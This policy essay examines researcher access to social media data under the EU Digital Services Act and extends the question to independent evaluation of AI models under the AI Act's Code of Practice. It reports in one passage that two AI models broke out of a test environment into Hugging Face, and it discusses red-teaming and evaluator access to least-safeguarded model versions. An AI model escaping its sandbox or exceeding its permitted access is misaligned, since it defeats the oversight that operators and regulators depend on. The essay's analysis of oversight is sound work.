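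Money is another obstacle. Pierri and colleagues write that researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the months of work it takes to get the data. They also point out that researchers, unlike the platforms, don't know what data the platforms have. The catalogues should have helped with this, but Weller called them highly superficial. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and APIs they already offered, while the fashion retailer Zalando lists A/B tests and moderation documents. Zalando's catalogue shows that a fuller list is feasible, at least for a retailer.

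### Gaps in the public data

More researchers have gained access through the public route, but the application processes differ widely between platforms, and Weller said that companies are not always responsive. Researchers who gain access may find that much of the data is missing.

During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, Bekavac and Palmieri ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded every post that the platforms' recommendation feeds delivered. They then looked for the same posts in Meta's Content Library and TikTok's research API. The Content Library's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the recorded Instagram posts. Meta has been lowering its thresholds, so that share may now be smaller.

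Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. This would be a serious problem for the team studying self-harm, because TikTok is likely to delete the videos they most need. TikTok's API also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser with each post. The missing information included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach, so researchers could learn much less about what the company does than about how people use the platform.

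The test accounts captured only a sample of what circulated during two elections, and the percentages could differ for other subjects. The missing fields are stronger evidence because they result from the API's design.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of this to X's failures on researcher access. The Commission found that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and contractually barred them from collecting data independently. The rest was for problems with X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

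X then proposed a plan to comply, promising free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid them to scrape public data. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026 after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will then check the result. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is. X could still block scrapers by technical means.

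X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accuses the Commission of reaching beyond its territory and of ignoring the legal separation between a company and its shareholders. The Commission had held Musk liable along with X's companies, and had referred to the turnover of everything he controls. These objections mostly concern whom the EU may fine rather than whether researchers should have data. They could still weaken the access right, because the DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover, and a narrower view of who is responsible would probably lower the cap. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens (Cook and Chan,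 *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Peers points out that nearly half the companies with designated services are not American.

The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A preliminary finding carries no fine, and the company can respond before any decision. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers, so the finding on access appears to remain open. AliExpress settled its case, which included access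 to public data, by making commitments.

Researchers have also gone to court themselves. Pierri and colleagues cite a German court decision that would have forced X to share data with researchers, but X challenged it. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press published an account of how researchers won a legal fight for X's data under the DSA. But Peers writes that case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court.

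The companies' main defence has been that the data is sensitive and researchers may mishandle it. Bekavac and Palmieri answer that X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. That is a strong reply for public posts, but it doesn't apply to the non-public data that vetted researchers want. In the consultation on the delegated act, X objected to giving access to raw data, while Amazon and Booking.com argued that only raw quantitative datasets should count. Some platforms told Pierri and colleagues that they would rather have researchers propose hypotheses for the company to test.

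### Whether the legal duty has worked

The record on public data partly supports Schaake's claim that a legal duty achieves what voluntary access does not. Tens of thousands of signatures did not keep CrowdTangle open, but a Commission decision got X to promise to restore the free access it had withdrawn in 2023. Meta says it designed its Content Library to meet its new legal duties. Britain has no such duty in force, and *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch there between the demand for independent evidence and the data available. But the DSA already applied to Meta when it closed CrowdTangle, and X has not yet had to show that it will keep its promise.

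For non-public data, voluntary access has so far produced more than Article 40, which had not led to a single approved application by September 2026. Meta worked with about two dozen prominent academics on studies of its platforms during the 2020 US election. But the collaboration illustrates Schaake's objection to access on a company's terms. Pierri and colleagues cite a later analysis that found the research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm around the election. The project's official independent observer concluded that laws like the DSA are indispensable.

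The first delays on the vetted route have come from regulators and universities, though Schaake mostly blames companies for keeping researchers out. The Commission took almost three years after the law's adoption to write the detailed rules, universities were not ready to apply, and one regulator handles most of the applications. More staff, clearer guidance and grants for applicants could fix much of that. It is still unknown how hard companies will resist, because a platform does not have to hand over data or formally object until a coordinator approves a request.

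## Extending access from platforms to AI models

In July 2022, Schaake and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced a competition for tools that test AI systems for illegal discrimination. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge* (2022), they argued that better tools would let officials and journalists check what companies claim about their algorithms, which would reduce fraud and push companies to compete on quality. Governments could also set broad goals without prescribing how to meet them. But Schaake and Clark called looking under the hood of proprietary systems "quasi-impossible".

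The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the competition, which grew out of a 2021 workshop in Toronto and offered $71,000 in prizes, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New AI Audit Challenge seeks designs for detecting bias in AI systems*. The four winners presented their work in June 2023 at Stanford HAI's *Advancing AI Audit* (2023), an event that Schaake helped organise. One winner was HateCheck, a set of test cases for software that detects hate speech. Anyone can use it on a detector that lets them submit text and see the result, but tools like this solve only part of the problem because they cannot make a company open its detector to outsiders.

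Schaake's Financial Times column *AI is too important to be monopolised*, probably from February 2024, is mostly about computing power. She welcomed the new US research resource and the EU's network of supercomputers, and near the end turned to scrutiny of AI companies' models. She wrote that the EU had been "smart" to give academics access to data in the DSA but had not explicitly done so in the AI Act, an omission that would let companies keep key details secret. With computing power alone, a university can't find out what a particular company trained its model on or how people use it.

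In March 2024 Schaake signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or cut off researchers who test their models in good faith. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) names her among the signatories, but she was not one of the organisers. The organisers' accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), argues that companies' terms of service deter such testing. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and the company may mistake this for misuse and close the account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that people who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar voluntary protections. The promises requested in the letter are weaker than the legal duty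 Schaake has demanded of platforms.

### How the Code of Practice changed between drafts

Later that year Schaake helped draft the Code of Practice, which describes one way for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to meet their extra duties under the AI Act. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, a condition the DSA does not have.

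Schaake chaired Working Group 4, on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from four groups jointly presented the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the whole process, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The drafts don't attribute individual measures to anyone, so the measures shouldn't be read as Schaake's own proposals.

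Measure 17, in the governance part of the first draft, would have developers allow "meaningful independent testing" of a model after its release. This "could include" giving independent researchers enough access and resources to study the model, and assurances that the company would not retaliate. The word "could" made these provisions for researchers optional, and the drafters left open when a safe harbour would be appropriate.

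The final text, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), is firmer about access but narrower about who gets it. Measure 3.5 now speaks of "independent external evaluators", the Code's term for outside parties that test a model. Companies that sign must give an "adequate number" of them free access to:

- the most capable version on the market
- its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, if available
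- the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

The company publishes its selection criteria and chooses the evaluators. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, and a rejected applicant can't turn to an equivalent of the Digital Services Coordinator, which decides on requests for platforms' non-public data.

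The measure also contains a safe harbour. The company may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for their tests or publications if they meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not intentionally access or use sensitive user data in breach of EU law, and they delete any they come across.
- They do not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
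- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing faults.

That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would make the risk materially worse. The signatories of the 2024 letter got much of what they wanted, but only for evaluators. A doctoral student who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, without being admitted as an evaluator, still seems to depend on the company's terms of service.

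A company also does not have to give access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or one that has since gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk. The company makes this comparison itself, separately for each risk. The exemption makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It should rarely cover a company's most advanced model, which usually scores higher than its predecessors.

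Appendix 3.5 covers outside evaluation in the full risk assessment that a company must complete before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and must agree to protect confidential business information. In return they can get much deeper access, including to the model's internal calculations where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. The appendix has no counterpart to the limit on delaying publication. If a company looks early enough and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

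The Code's transparency chapter does less for researchers. Its standard form has columns showing whether each item of information about a model is intended for the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models), national authorities or businesses that build on the model, but no column for researchers. The chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information.

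### Who signed, and what enforcement has followed

In August 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Researchers can download some of those developers' models and test them without permission, but downloading a model doesn't give researchers access to records of how people use it.

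A company that has not signed must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections since 2 August 2026. The office can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

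The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The office also opened a complaints tool that anyone can use. A researcher denied access by a company could complain there, but a complaint only asks the office to act and does not give the researcher a right to access the model.

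The office has few people for this work; Stan (2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter, including Schaake, called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. In their joint statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They asked for better protection of whistleblowers, but not for a researchers' right of access.

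In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A regulator that learns of incidents this way would benefit from outsiders who can look for problems before a company announces them.

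### The self-harm question, asked of a chatbot

The Dutch team that wanted to know whether a video platform recommends self-harm content to minors might also ask how a chatbot responds to teenagers who talk about hurting themselves. They could write conversations for invented 14-year-olds, run them thousands of times and score the answers. This would show how often the safeguards fail, and whether they fail more often in long conversations.

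To do this under Measure 3.5, the team would have to persuade the company to admit it as an evaluator for that risk. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists public mental health only as an example of what else a company should consider. The company could plausibly decide that self-harm does not qualify, because much weaker chatbots can also give a teenager dangerous advice. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk therefore leaves out a harm on the DSA's list.

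Even with full access to the model, the team would not learn what real teenagers asked or were told. Researchers can count public posts on a social media platform, but almost everything people write to a chatbot is private. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the time, no outside team had a legal right to the records behind that estimate. Measure 3.5 mentions privacy-preserving logs as one way for a company to monitor its model, but does not require the company to share them.

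The DSA may give researchers such a right, at least for ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027. Researchers could then apply for non-public data through the vetted route, and OpenAI would have to give eligible researchers any data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

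It is unclear whether this covers ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, and that many conversations involve no web search. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may still be covered as one of the "related systems" whose risks the DSA requires a search engine to assess.

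Under the narrow reading, the Dutch team could request data on which websites ChatGPT cites to under-18s who ask about self-harm. Under the broad reading, the team could also ask how often ChatGPT's safeguards were triggered during ordinary chats and what OpenAI's own experiments with them found. OpenAI could supply both as totals by age group, without disclosing any conversations. Requests for transcripts would be much harder to justify, because people tell chatbots things they would never post, and removing a user's name may not hide their identity.

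The team would probably have to apply to Coimisiún na Meán again, because OpenAI files its DSA reports through an Irish company. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But less than two weeks later, Weller said that coordinators had approved no applications, so AlgorithmWatch may still have been waiting for its data. In the talk that Bruns reported, she also explained that the DSA has no category for large AI platforms. These duties might therefore not apply to a popular chatbot without a search function.

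### Access that companies grant voluntarily

Two companies have given some outsiders more access than the Code requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

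OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Route | Who chooses the outsiders | What they may examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
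| DSA, vetted researchers | The national coordinator | The data that an approved project needs | Researchers must publish free of charge |
| Code, Measure 3.5 | The company, using published criteria | A released model, including its least protected version | A delay of 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| Code, Appendix 3.5 | The company | A model during its full risk assessment | Evaluators must protect confidential business information |
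| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redactions and requested delays |

Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners is apt for how closely METR can look, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR has no legal right to stay if Anthropic ends the arrangement. Schaake sees this weakness in voluntary oversight generally. CrowdTangle's users also had good access until Meta lost interest.

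By choosing the evaluators, the companies also affect which questions get asked. All four organisations specialise in AI, and METR works with both companies. A psychologist who studies teenagers would probably ask different questions. Redactions matter less if evaluators can say how much the company removed and why than if the company alone decides what is confidential. Even so, voluntary access has an advantage in depth, because people inside a company can notice a problem that they would not have known to describe in an application to a regulator.

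A law can also require outside examination, so that it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and will resemble the DSA's audits more than its researcher access. If the audit standard doesn't cover teenagers and self-harm, the audits are unlikely to answer the Dutch team's question.

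### Objections to opening up AI models

Security is a stronger objection to giving researchers access to AI models than to platform data. A model without safeguards might help someone plan an attack, and a stolen copy could not be recalled. The Code accounts for these risks by letting companies provide access on their own premises or hardware, and give fewer people access to the least protected version. But it is hard to see how security could justify refusing a researcher the ordinary version, which the company already offers to the public.

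Access also costs companies money, because tests use computing power and staff have to support the evaluators. The expense is small for OpenAI or Google but could be serious for a start-up, and the Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help. The safety chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, and warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. That would make the cost objection much stronger, but raising the threshold would answer it better than closing the most advanced models to outsiders.

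There may also be too few qualified evaluators. The first draft acknowledged that the field was immature, and the final text excuses companies that look for a qualified evaluator and find none. This gives companies an incentive to set criteria so demanding that nobody qualifies. More access would help to train more people, as would prizes like those of the AI Audit Challenge. Many useful tests also need less specialised skill than a study of bioweapons. For example, a team of psychologists could judge a chatbot's answers to teenagers without seeing the model's internal calculations.

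In July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He has a point about outside testing. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models, but its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", while the Code generally requires both. Companies aren't forced to accept the Code, which is voluntary and which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to comply with the Act. But this also means a company can avoid the Code's rules on evaluators by not signing, as long as it satisfies the AI Office in another way. Only a change to the Act could give researchers a right that doesn't depend on a company's signature. Schaake pointed out this gap in her 2024 column.
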